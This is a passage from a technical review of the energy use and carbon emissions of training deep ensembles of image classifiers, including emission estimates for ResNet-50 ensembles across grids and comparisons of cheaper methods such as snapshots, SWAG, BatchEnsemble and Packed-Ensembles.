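Carbon intensity is the hardest term to define. Average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total output. Marginal intensity is based on the emissions from the power stations that would respond to a little extra demand, and Dodge and colleagues prefer it for deciding where and when to run a job. Companies may also subtract the clean energy they buy. For the Iowa centre, this lowers the figure from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh, even though Google counts only clean energy produced on the same local grid in the same hour. Dodge and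 colleagues advise against choosing a location based on such purchases, because buying clean energy is not the same as consuming it. The estimates below use average intensities without subtracting clean energy purchases.

### Calculators, trackers and power meters

The simplest tools need no access to the computer used for training. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Machine Learning Emissions Calculator, where the user enters the type of GPU, the training time and the location. The calculator uses a fixed power for the GPU and a carbon intensity for the location, so it gives the same answer whether the GPU was busy or waiting for data.

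CodeCarbon runs alongside the training code and reads the processors' own power sensors. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) gives its formula:

energy = (GPU reading + CPU reading + estimated memory energy) × PUE

The memory estimate assumes 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes. Dodge and colleagues' tool records only the GPU's energy, because cloud customers often share the other parts of a server. It matches each five-minute interval with the grid's marginal emissions at that time. Carbontracker can forecast a whole run from its first epoch, and its energy forecasts were off by 4.9% to 19.1% in the tests reported in *Carbontracker* (2020).

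Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked two of these approaches against a power meter at the wall socket, using 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one GPU. Both were off by up to 40%. The fixed 300 watts that Fischer took from the Lacoste calculator was too high for small models and too low for large ones. CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models better but was always too low, often by more than 100 watts, because it leaves out parts such as the power supply. If a reading is 40% too low, the true figure is 1.67 times the reading.

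Fischer measured only prediction, so the errors may differ for training. The size of the errors also varies across other comparisons. *The More the Merrier?* (Omar, Bogner and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which CodeCarbon's estimates were only a few percentage points too low. Patterson and colleagues found that the Lacoste calculator's estimates for large language models were between 0.53 and 1.64 times their own figures.

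These errors matter less when comparing an ensemble with one of its members. If a tool underestimates one network's energy use by 30%, it should underestimate the others' by about 30% too, so the ratio is still M.

### Five and ten ResNet-50 networks

One ResNet-50 takes 8.75 hours on a single A100 with NVIDIA's code. For the power, the best available measurement comes from a language model that Dodge and colleagues trained on 256 A100s for 192 hours. It used 13,812 kWh, or 281 watts per GPU. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, multiply GPU energy by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and other computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. One network therefore takes

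8.75 hours × 0.281 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 = 5.1 kWh

| | One network | Five networks | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 8.75 | 44 | 88 |
| Energy used by the GPUs | 2.5 kWh | 12.3 kWh | 24.6 kWh |
| Energy with all overheads | 5.1 kWh | 25.7 kWh | 51.3 kWh |
| Emissions in Quebec (0.020 kg per kWh) | 0.10 kg | 0.51 kg | 1.0 kg |
| Emissions in Texas (0.332 kg per kWh) | 1.7 kg | 8.5 kg | 17 kg |
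| Emissions in Mumbai (0.920 kg per kWh) | 4.7 kg | 24 kg | 47 kg |

Morrison and colleagues obtained the Texas intensity from their data centre and its electricity supplier. The other two intensities come from Lacoste and colleagues and date from 2019 or earlier, so they show the range between clean and coal-heavy grids rather than current conditions in those places. Some clean grids are now well below 0.020 kg per kWh. *Energy-Aware Ensemble Learning for Coffee Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports energy and emissions that imply about 0.0035 kg per kWh. At that intensity, training five ResNet-50s would emit 90 grams.

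The A100 estimate assumes that training an image classifier draws as much power as training a language model, but a measurement on other hardware gives a similar result. *Performance and Power* (2024) reports that one pass through ImageNet with ResNet-50 used 31.5 watt-hours on a Graphcore processor. At that rate, ninety passes would use 2.8 kWh, compared with 2.5 kWh for the A100 before overheads.

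The server overhead is less certain. The factor of 1.74 applies to recent AI data centres. Component measurements by Dodge and colleagues imply a factor of only 1.34, but they leave out fans and power supplies. With a factor of 1.34, training five networks would take about 20 kWh instead of 26.

Older hardware and slower code make a bigger difference. Patterson and colleagues put the average power of a V100, including its share of the server, at 325 watts. At that power, training five networks at full precision on V100s would use about 165 kWh and emit 55 kg in Texas, more than six times as much as on A100s. Mixed precision would lower these figures to 47 kWh and 16 kg.

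### Emissions and log-likelihood

Training each additional ResNet-50 in Texas emits another 1.7 kg, but the improvement in negative log-likelihood (NLL) gets smaller each time. The next table combines this emissions figure with Ashukha and colleagues' calibrated results for the same design, assuming that every network trains for 8.75 hours.

| Ensemble grows from | NLL gained | NLL gained per added network | Added emissions | Emissions per 0.01 nats |
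|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 networks | 0.112 | 0.028 | 6.8 kg | 0.6 kg |
| 5 to 10 networks | 0.018 | 0.0036 | 8.5 kg | 4.7 kg |
| 10 to 50 networks | 0.017 | 0.0004 | 68 kg | 40 kg |

Training enough networks to gain 0.01 nats therefore emits about eight times as much carbon when an ensemble grows from five to ten networks as when it grows from one to five, and about 66 times as much beyond ten. These figures are averages over each range. Within the first few networks, the gain from each added network falls steeply, as in the 2017 Inception results.

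Using the Mumbai figure would nearly triple the emissions in the table, and using the Quebec figure would cut them to about a seventeenth. The ratios between the rows would stay the same.

### Location, hardware and data centre

Patterson and colleagues estimated how much the choice of location, processor and data centre can change the emissions from a given training task. Location matters most, changing emissions by a factor of about 5 to 10 even within one country and one company. Processors designed for machine learning are 2 to 5 times as efficient as general ones, and cloud data centres are 1.4 to 2 times as efficient as typical ones. Multiplied together, these ranges give a factor of 14 to 100, which is more than the tenfold difference between training one network and training an ensemble of ten.

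Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, compared training for one translation task in 2017 and 2021. The 2017 baseline was a Transformer, a common language-model design, on a P100 GPU in an average data centre. By 2021, a better design on Google's own processors gave the same quality with 83 times less energy and 747 times lower emissions. The new design was 4.2 times as fast, the processors reduced energy by a factor of 13.7, and the data centre reduced it by a factor of 1.4. Cleaner electricity accounts for the remaining factor of about nine in emissions.

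Most of these researchers worked at Google, and the comparison favours its data centres. The comparison's baseline is also dated. The 2022 paper already counts the V100 and A100 as processors suited to machine learning, so anyone training on an A100 already has much of the hardware saving. The main choice left is where to train, and by the figures above, training 46 networks in Quebec emits as much carbon as training one in Mumbai.

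It is less clear whether moving a job reduces the world's emissions. Lacoste and colleagues point out that if most people chose clean locations, the servers there would fill up and other work would have to run elsewhere. Patterson and colleagues (2021) reply that data centres have idle capacity and room to expand, and that demand for clean energy pays for more wind and solar power. Both arguments can be right over different periods, since a full data centre takes time to expand.

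Timing has a smaller effect. Dodge and colleagues used records of marginal emissions from 16 cloud regions in 2020 to calculate the savings from starting a job at the best moment within 24 hours. A six-hour job emitted 14.5% less on average, or 19.0% less if it could also pause when the grid was dirty. For a nine-day job, the savings were only 0.5% and 2.4%. These figures assume perfect forecasts of the grid's emissions. An ensemble suits such scheduling because it consists of separate jobs, each only 8.75 hours long in the ResNet-50 example.

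Spreading one network over many GPUs saves time but can increase the total energy. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), training a weather-forecasting network used 116 kWh on four H100s and 145 kWh on sixteen with the same total batch size. Each of the sixteen GPUs processed fewer examples at a time, which probably made it less efficient. Training the members of a deep ensemble at the same time on separate GPUs avoids this increase. Larger batches can also save energy. In the 2024 server measurements, increasing a ResNet's batch size from 512 to 4,096 raised the power by 1 kW but reduced total energy by a factor of four.

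### How far outside estimates have erred

Estimates by people without access to the original records can be badly wrong. In the best-known case, a 2019 study from the University of Massachusetts estimated that the automated search Google researchers used to find the Evolved Transformer, a language-model design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

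They traced the overestimate to two causes. The outside researchers assumed the search trained full-size networks, but it used a small substitute task. That mistake accounts for a factor of 18.7. The outside researchers also assumed an older GPU, an average data centre and an average electricity supply, which together account for a factor of about 5.

Later papers made a larger mistake by treating the emissions of the whole search as those of training one network. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer once emits 2.4 kg, about 1/120,000 of the figure those papers repeated. Patterson and colleagues consider the original error understandable because the team that ran the search had published so little information.

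The footprint of an ensemble study can likewise be mistaken for that of a single ensemble. At the rate calculated above, training the 50 ImageNet networks in Ashukha and colleagues' study would emit about 85 kg in Texas. The study tested many ensemble sizes, and training one ensemble of five would emit a tenth as much.

### What drives the differences between models

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, contacted the first author on each of 500 papers and obtained enough information to estimate the emissions of 95 models. Of these, 35 were ImageNet classifiers. Emissions ranged from less than 10 kg to about 100,000 kg.

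Most of this range came from differences in training time and in the carbon intensity of the electricity. Training time varied from 15 minutes to more than 400,000 processor-hours, with a median of 72 processor-hours. Carbon intensity averaged about 0.51 kg per kWh for the 38 models trained mainly on coal power and 0.10 for the 19 trained mainly on hydroelectricity. The processors' rated power made little difference because it varied only from 180 to 300 watts. Hardware can still matter, as Patterson and colleagues found, because an efficient processor saves energy mainly by finishing sooner, which appears in this survey as shorter training time.

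Only about 15% of the authors replied, and the survey used rated power and left out data-centre overhead. It is therefore a more reliable guide to what drives emissions than to exact totals. By the survey's measure, an ensemble of ten well-tuned ResNet-50s, at 88 GPU-hours, is close to the median model.

ImageNet was the only task on which more accurate models tended to have higher emissions, and even there the relationship was loose. The two most accurate classifiers had the highest emissions, but the classifier with the third-highest emissions was only 76% accurate.

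Network size can affect energy use far more than the number of networks in the ensemble. Dodge and colleagues measured the GPU energy used to train five vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, on ImageNet. The figures in the table include the same overheads as before and again assume Texas electricity.

| Vision transformer | GPU-hours on V100s | Measured GPU energy, one network | Estimated emissions, five networks |
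|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 19 | 1.7 kWh | 5.9 kg |
| Small | 19 | 2.2 kWh | 7.6 kg |
| Base | 21 | 4.7 kWh | 16 kg |
| Large | 360 | 93.3 kWh | 323 kg |
| Huge | 864 | 237.6 kWh | 824 kg |

Training one Huge network took about 50 times as much energy as training one Base network. The runs differed in length, however, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. Nineteen hours is short for ImageNet training on a V100, and the smaller runs may have stopped early. Training an ensemble of large transformers is still likely to emit hundreds of kilograms, rather than the 8.5 kg calculated for ResNet-50s.

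### Manufacturing and a comparison with a language model

The formula covers only electricity. Making the processors also causes emissions, which researchers usually spread over the hours the processors will run. Morrison and colleagues use 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, assuming a four-year life. They call this a rough approximation because GPU manufacturers do not publish their manufacturing emissions.

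At this rate, manufacturing adds 0.11 kg for one ResNet-50, 0.57 kg for five and 1.1 kg for ten. These manufacturing emissions equal 7% of the emissions from electricity in Texas and slightly exceed them in Quebec. Moving to ever cleaner grids therefore has a limited effect, and on the cleanest ones the best way to reduce emissions further is to use fewer GPU-hours. Manufacturing emissions per hour of use are higher for a GPU that is idle for much of its life.

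Training ten ResNet-50s in Texas emits about 18 kg of CO2, including emissions from manufacturing the hardware. An average American car emits that much in 46 miles, according to US government figures cited by Dodge and colleagues.

Developing large language models emits far more carbon. Morrison and colleagues added up the emissions from developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the same overheads and the same Texas electricity for most of the work. The total was 4,251 tonnes, about 230,000 times the emissions of the ten-network ensemble. Electricity for the final training runs alone accounted for 647 tonnes, about 38,000 times the emissions from the ensemble's electricity.

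The gap between those two totals comes mostly from development. Excluding the generation of training data, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, so counting only the final runs would understate the impact by a factor of about five. Development adds to the emissions of image classifiers too. In Texas, the electricity for a 16-run search for settings and one final ResNet-50 emits 29 kg, compared with 36 kg for the same search and five final models.

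### Measurements of ensembles

The few published energy measurements of ensembles cover other kinds of models. Omar and colleagues combined two to four traditional classifiers, such as decision trees and support vector machines, on four tabular datasets. They measured energy use with CodeCarbon and repeated each test 30 times.

| Ensemble size | Energy for training and testing | Accuracy (F1 score) |
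|---|---|---|
| 2 | 478 joules | 0.782 |
| 3 | 765 joules | 0.774 |
| 4 | 1,048 joules | 0.780 |

In a study by Omar and colleagues, energy rose by about 285 joules with each added model, while accuracy did not improve. The lack of improvement is weak evidence about deep ensembles, because the study's ensembles combined methods of very different quality, with average F1 scores from 0.516 to 0.800. Omar and colleagues warn against applying their results to deep learning.

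They also found that training each model on a separate part of the data reduced energy use by about 46% and barely changed accuracy. This would be riskier for deep ensembles, since even training on bootstrap samples made the original ensembles worse. Splitting the images equally among five networks would leave each with only 20% of them.

The study of coffee leaves is more relevant here because it used neural networks to recognise plant diseases in photographs. Training one network took 0.124 kWh on average, while running and combining a pair of trained networks took 0.007 kWh. The pairs mixed designs such as MobileNet and ResNet, so they were not deep ensembles in the usual sense. The CPU used most of the energy, which would be unusual for training on ImageNet.

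The missing measurements are a small problem for training. The members of a deep ensemble train separately, so measuring the energy used to train one network and multiplying by the number of members should give nearly the right total. Prediction is harder to estimate this way because the ensemble can load and resize each image once for all its members.

### When prediction overtakes training

For ResNet-50s trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, the break-even point between training and prediction is about 346 million images (3 × 90 × 1.28 million). Ensemble size does not affect it because it multiplies both training and prediction. For CIFAR networks trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, the break-even point is 30 million images.

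A service that classifies a million images a day would reach 346 million in just over 11 months, but a clinic that classifies a thousand a day would need more than 900 years. Researchers who test an ensemble once on 50,000 images use almost all their energy on training.

The calculation assumes that each image passes once through every member and that arithmetic takes the same energy in prediction as in training. In practice, several things move the break-even point:

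- **Altered copies of each image.** Averaging over six copies takes six times as much computation per image and lowers the break-even point to 58 million images.
- **Cascades.** A system that sends easy images through only one network uses less energy per image and reaches the break-even point later.
- **Small batches.** Fischer found that classifying 4 images at a time took more energy per image than classifying 16. If prediction needs twice as much energy per operation as training, the break-even point is 173 million images.
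- **The search for settings.** If S search runs come before the M final ones, the break-even point is 346 million × (S + M)/M. With 16 search runs, that is 5.9 billion images for one network but 1.5 billion for an ensemble of five.

Operation counts are also only a rough guide to energy use. Patterson and colleagues (2022) explain that fetching a number from main memory can take about 6,000 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. This does not affect the ratio between an ensemble and its members, which all perform the same operations, but it matters when comparing an ensemble with a larger network of another design, because 45% fewer FLOPs does not necessarily mean 45% less energy.

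For widely used systems, prediction probably uses more energy than training. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that prediction makes up 80% to 90% of machine-learning computation. If a service in Texas classified a million images a day for three years, using five ResNet-50s instead of one would add about 7 kg of emissions from training and about 22 kg from prediction.

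## Which cheaper methods come close to a deep ensemble?

Several methods that need less training match a deep ensemble in some settings, but none does so reliably. Packed-Ensembles, which trains a few narrow networks side by side, matched a deep ensemble of four ResNet-50s on CIFAR in about 60% of the training time, but was less accurate on ImageNet. Collecting many sets of weights from one long training run can cut training on CIFAR by a factor of two to five, but each prediction then takes more computation. Dropout and similar methods, which vary a single trained network, perform only about as well as one to six independently trained networks, however many predictions they average.

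### What a fair comparison requires

Few methods reduce all three of training computation, storage and prediction computation. The table compares these quantities for M members, or M predictions per image, with those for one ordinary network. BatchEnsemble and MIMO each put several members inside one network.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Arithmetic per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M |
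| Snapshots from one training run | 1 | M | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | about 1 | 1 | M |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 to M | about 1 | M |
| MIMO | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| One network, altered copies of each image | 1 | 1 | M |

The ranking of methods therefore depends on whether the comparison holds training or prediction computation fixed. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a deep ensemble of M networks takes M times as much training as dropout but about as much computation at prediction. An ensemble of five networks thus takes five times as much training as dropout, but a tenth of the computation at prediction if dropout uses 50 passes.

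Every method should also get the same amount of tuning. In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) ran 20 trials to choose the learning rate and weight decay for each method except the deep ensemble, which reused the settings tuned for one network. Ashukha and colleagues mostly took each method's settings from the paper that proposed it. They warn that a poor choice of learning rate or of when to save weights can cancel out the computation a method saves.

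Finally, a temperature should be fitted separately for each method, because otherwise the effect of a better temperature can be mistaken for an advantage of the method. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, which did not use temperature scaling, dropout lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 0.237 to 0.210, although accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.6%. Fitting a single temperature to the network without dropout might have lowered the NLL as much. Ashukha and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every method, and dropout then had almost no advantage with VGG16 on the same dataset.

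### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ashukha and colleagues put all methods on one scale by asking how many independently trained networks would do as well. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method that averages k predictions is

DEE(k) = the smallest size l ≥ 1 at which a deep ensemble's calibrated log-likelihood is at least the method's

Both log-likelihoods are means over repeated runs. Linear interpolation between whole ensemble sizes allows fractional scores. For example, ten snapshots of a ResNet50 on ImageNet have a calibrated NLL of 0.843, which gives a score of 3.2, equivalent to slightly more than three independent networks.

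The next table gives the DEE for 100 predictions per image on CIFAR and 50 on ImageNet. Snapshots, cyclical Langevin sampling and fast geometric ensembling collect weights during one long training run. SWAG draws weights from a distribution fitted near the end of a run.

| | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet50, ImageNet |
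|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 33.8 | 32.6 | 100 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 10.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 18.8 | – |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | – | 1.4 | – | 1.5 | – |

With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, 100 SWAG samples match two independently trained networks, and 100 snapshots match about 33. With WideResNet, the snapshots match 100 networks, the highest possible result because the largest deep ensemble had 100 members. The independently trained WideResNets may have been undertrained.

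The DEE scale exaggerates differences between large ensembles, because most of a deep ensemble's improvement comes from the first few networks. SWAG, with a DEE of 2, lowered the NLL of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.150 to 0.131, half the improvement from ten independent networks. The 100 snapshots reached 0.107, only slightly better than the 0.112 of those ten networks.

### Snapshots from one training run

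Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divided one training run into M cycles. At the start of each cycle the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, jumps to a high value α₀, and it then falls almost to zero:

α(t) = (α₀/2) × [cos(π × ((t − 1) mod C) / C) + 1]

Here t is the training step and C is the number of steps in a cycle. As the learning rate falls, the network settles into a solution, and the program saves its weights as a snapshot. The next jump in the learning rate pushes the network away from that solution, so the next snapshot can differ. The ensemble averages the probabilities from only the last few snapshots, because the early ones are usually less accurate.

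Huang and colleagues compared three ways to use the training budget of one network: a single ordinary run, a set of snapshots, and a deep ensemble whose members each trained for a fifth or a sixth of the epochs. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-100 test images that each method misclassified, with α₀ = 0.2 for the snapshots.

| Design | One network | Short independent runs | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
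| ResNet-110 | 28.0% | 24.5% | 24.2% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 23.6% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| DenseNet-40 | 24.4% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| DenseNet-100 | 19.3% | 18.4% | 17.4% |

On CIFAR-100, short independent runs did nearly as well as snapshots with the three smaller designs. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging several briefly trained networks. The snapshots' advantage was clearest with DenseNet-100, a large network that is hard to train from scratch in 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, for all four designs, snapshots with α₀ = 0.2 did better than one ordinary network and the short runs did worse.

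For DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as an ensemble of two fully trained networks. Any number of cycles from four to eight worked about equally well within the 300 epochs. Two cycles gave the ensemble too few members, and ten made each cycle too short. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where two snapshots lowered the ResNet-50's error from 24.0% to 23.3% and three lowered it only to 23.96%. Huang and colleagues reported only error rates, so their results don't show whether the probabilities also improved.

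The jumps in learning rate are essential. Combining snapshots from an ordinary schedule barely helped, and the last few snapshots made very similar predictions. Huang and colleagues also measured the error along a straight line between the weights of two snapshots. With the cyclical schedule, the error usually rose in between, which suggests that the snapshots had reached different solutions. The last two snapshots from the ordinary schedule appeared to have reached the same solution.

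Ashukha and colleagues trained for much longer than the usual time for one network, adding 40 epochs per snapshot on CIFAR and 45 on ImageNet. Fast geometric ensembling saves weights more often. After 160 epochs of normal training, it raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two or four epochs and saves the weights once per cycle. The next table lists the training epochs calculated from these schedules, assuming 90 epochs for an ordinary ResNet50.

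| | Predictions per image | Epochs | DEE | Epochs for an equally good deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots, ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4,000 | 32.6 | 9,780 |
| Snapshots, ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4,000 | 6.2 | 1,860 |
| Snapshots, ResNet50, ImageNet | 50 | 2,250 | 4.2 | 378 |
| Fast geometric, WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 200 | 4.4 | 1,320 |
| Fast geometric, WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 560 | 9.5 | 2,850 |

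On average over the CIFAR experiments, methods that collect weights during one run needed between a fifth and half as many training epochs as equally good deep ensembles. But they needed up to 25 times as much computation at prediction and had to store many more sets of weights. Snapshots sometimes needed more training than the equivalent deep ensemble, with more than twice as much for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 and about six times as much on ImageNet. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the published learning-rate schedule was a poor choice for ImageNet.

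Fast geometric ensembling appears to give the best results for its training time in the table, partly because the deep ensemble was trained on a long schedule. A single WideResNet from the fast geometric run had a calibrated NLL of 0.770 on CIFAR-100 after about 164 epochs, while an ordinary one had 0.797 after 300. Training each member of the deep ensemble on a shorter, better schedule would therefore probably reduce this advantage. The method also did much worse on ImageNet, where 50 sets of weights performed only as well as a deep ensemble of 1.5 networks.

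### Sampling around one solution

Dropout, variational inference, the Laplace approximation and SWAG all start from one solution and average predictions over variations of it, and their scores soon stop rising with more samples. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, SWAG's DEE is 1.5 for ten samples and only 2.0 for a hundred. Snapshots and cyclical Langevin sampling can move between solutions, and their scores on CIFAR keep rising. This difference fits the finding by Fort and colleagues that variations of one network mostly repeat its predictions.

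SWAG is the strongest of these four methods. After 160 epochs of ordinary training, it continues training at a constant learning rate, records how the weights move, and fits a Gaussian distribution to them with 20 main directions of variation. Storing those directions takes as much memory as 20 more networks, so SWAG needs more storage than the two to six independent networks that would match it.

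Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra storage, but it can lengthen training. Ashukha and colleagues trained WideResNets with dropout for 400 epochs instead of 300, because dropout slows learning. On CIFAR-100, averaging 100 predictions gave a calibrated NLL of 0.751, compared with 0.797 for an ordinary network and 0.595 for an ensemble of ten independent networks.

On CIFAR, variational inference performed as well as a deep ensemble of 1.3 to 2.6 networks, and it took another 100 epochs after ordinary training. These results predate IVON, a variational optimiser from 2024, so they don't show how well newer forms of variational inference would do.

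### Several members inside one network

BatchEnsemble stores one full set of weights and gives each member two short lists of multipliers for every layer. If w_ab is the shared weight between input b and output a, member i uses

w_ab × r_i,a × s_i,b

where r_i holds one multiplier for each output and s_i one for each input. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and four members add 4,096 multipliers, an increase of 1.6%. Four independent networks would need 1,048,576 weights. The arithmetic per prediction still grows with the number of members, although a graphics processor can handle them all in one batch. Training takes about as much arithmetic as for one network if each member sees only its share of every batch, and about M times as much if every member sees every image.

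MIMO (multi-input multi-output) changes only a network's first and last layers, so that it takes M images at once and makes M predictions. During training, the images are different, and each output learns to classify its own image. To classify a new image, MIMO takes M copies of it and averages the predictions. Masksembles resembles dropout but uses a fixed pattern of switched-off units for each ensemble member.

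Packed-Ensembles keeps the members fully separate. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, divided each layer into groups that exchange no information, so that one wide layer holds several narrow networks. Relative to one ordinary network, the number of weights is roughly

α² / (M × γ)

where α widens the layers and γ splits each member into further groups. With M = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, the result is four half-width networks that together have as many weights as one ordinary network. This is the same division that Lobacheva and colleagues found worthwhile in their experiments with a fixed number of parameters. Setting α = M and γ = 1 gives an ordinary deep ensemble.

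Laurent and colleagues compared all these methods, with four members each. The table gives the NLL without temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.238 | 0.211 | 1.016 | 0.905 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.257 | 0.255 | 1.236 | 1.788 |
| MIMO | 0.228 | 0.197 | 0.962 | 0.876 |
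| Masksembles | 0.188 | 0.175 | 1.054 | 0.832 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.178 | 0.137 | 0.858 | 0.703 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

Packed-Ensembles achieved 73% of the deep ensemble's improvement with ResNet-18 and essentially all of it with ResNet-50, using about a sixth of the deep ensemble's weights. Narrowing a ResNet-18 seems to remove capacity it needs, while a ResNet-50 can lose some without harm. Temperature scaling would probably lower the single networks' NLL and shrink every method's gain. It should hardly change the comparison between Packed-Ensembles and deep ensembles of ResNet-50s, because their calibration errors were similar (both 0.8% on CIFAR-10, and 2.0% and 2.6% respectively on CIFAR-100).

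The lack of temperature scaling matters far more for the WideResNets on CIFAR-100, which are not in the table. Laurent and colleagues trained them with mixup and label smoothing, and the deep ensemble had an expected calibration error of 22.9%, compared with 15.6% for one network. Its NLL was 0.903, much worse than the 0.678 for Packed-Ensembles, but fitting a temperature might remove much of that difference. Packed-Ensembles was also more accurate, at 83.9% compared with 82.5%.

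The training procedure favours Packed-Ensembles, because Laurent and colleagues kept the weights from the epoch at which the packed ensemble as a whole was most accurate, but chose the best epoch for each member of the deep ensemble separately. Small leads are also unreliable. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50s, Packed-Ensembles was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the deep ensemble, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.43 points between runs.

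All the members of a packed ensemble see the same images in the same order, but a very small source of randomness was enough to keep them from being too similar. Four packed ResNet-50s that started from identical weights and trained in exactly the same way reached 77.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Allowing the tiny variations in arithmetic that graphics processors normally produce raised accuracy to 80.9%, and adding different starting weights and image orders raised it only to 81.1%.

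Counting operations overstates the savings. The next table gives measured speeds for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100, using one RTX 3090 graphics processor.

| | Seconds per epoch, 32-bit | Seconds per epoch, 16-bit | Images classified per second, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 37 | 22 | 5,718 |
| MIMO | 38 | 24 | 5,649 |
| BatchEnsemble | 59 | 54 | 1,916 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 175 | 52 | 3,440 |
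| Deep ensemble | 145 | 85 | 1,609 |

A packed ensemble needs 23% fewer operations than one network but takes 2.3 times as long to train with 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, it takes longer to train than four separate networks, so it saves training time only in 16-bit precision. Laurent and colleagues attribute the slow training to grouped layers, which spend much of their time moving data to and from memory.

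On ImageNet, Packed-Ensembles was less accurate than the deep ensemble with both architectures that Laurent and colleagues tried. A packed ResNet-50 with α = 3 had more than twice as many weights as a single ResNet-50, but its accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 77.8% for the single network and 79.2% for the deep ensemble. With a much larger version of ResNet-50, accuracy was 81.3% for the packed network, 80.2% for the single network and 82.1% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single network in both cases.

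The packed ensembles did better on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the packed ResNet-50 improved NLL by about two-thirds as much as the deep ensemble did. It was also better than the deep ensemble at identifying photographs of textures as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.882 against 0.834.

### Conflicting results for BatchEnsemble

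Thuy and Benoit judged BatchEnsemble much more favourably. They trained LeNet-5, a small network with about 81,000 weights, to recognise five industrial parts in 5,100 computer-generated images. Costs in the table are relative to those of one network.

| | Members | Accuracy | NLL | Training time | Prediction time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 97.7% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
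| Deep ensemble | 8 | 98.5% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8 | 98.7% | 0.050 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| Snapshots | 8 | 97.2% | 0.105 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| MIMO | 3 | 96.6% | 0.106 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

BatchEnsemble gained 89% of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL with less than a quarter of the training time. A deep ensemble of four networks did about as well as the BatchEnsemble of eight, with an NLL of 0.050, but took about twice as long to train. Snapshots and MIMO did no better than a single network. Each of the eight snapshots trained for only 25 epochs, and the early ones were much less accurate than the later ones.

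BatchEnsemble also did well when the test included ten kinds of part that were absent from training. Thuy and Benoit rejected the most uncertain predictions, which a factory might pass to a person, and measured accuracy on the rest. Any prediction for an unknown part counted as wrong. When they kept only the most certain predictions, about 45% of the single network's were right, compared with about 65% of the deep ensemble's. BatchEnsemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble at every level of rejection. Ensemble size mattered more than it did on familiar parts. Using four members instead of eight lowered accuracy by five to eight percentage points when few predictions remained.

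By contrast, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that BatchEnsemble behaves much like a single network. With ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble's NLL was 0.230, close to the single network's 0.237, while the deep ensemble's was 0.152. On the most heavily damaged images, the NLL was 2.357 for BatchEnsemble, 2.545 for the single network and 1.682 for the deep ensemble. Disagreement between members, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. In a test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's four members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same class.

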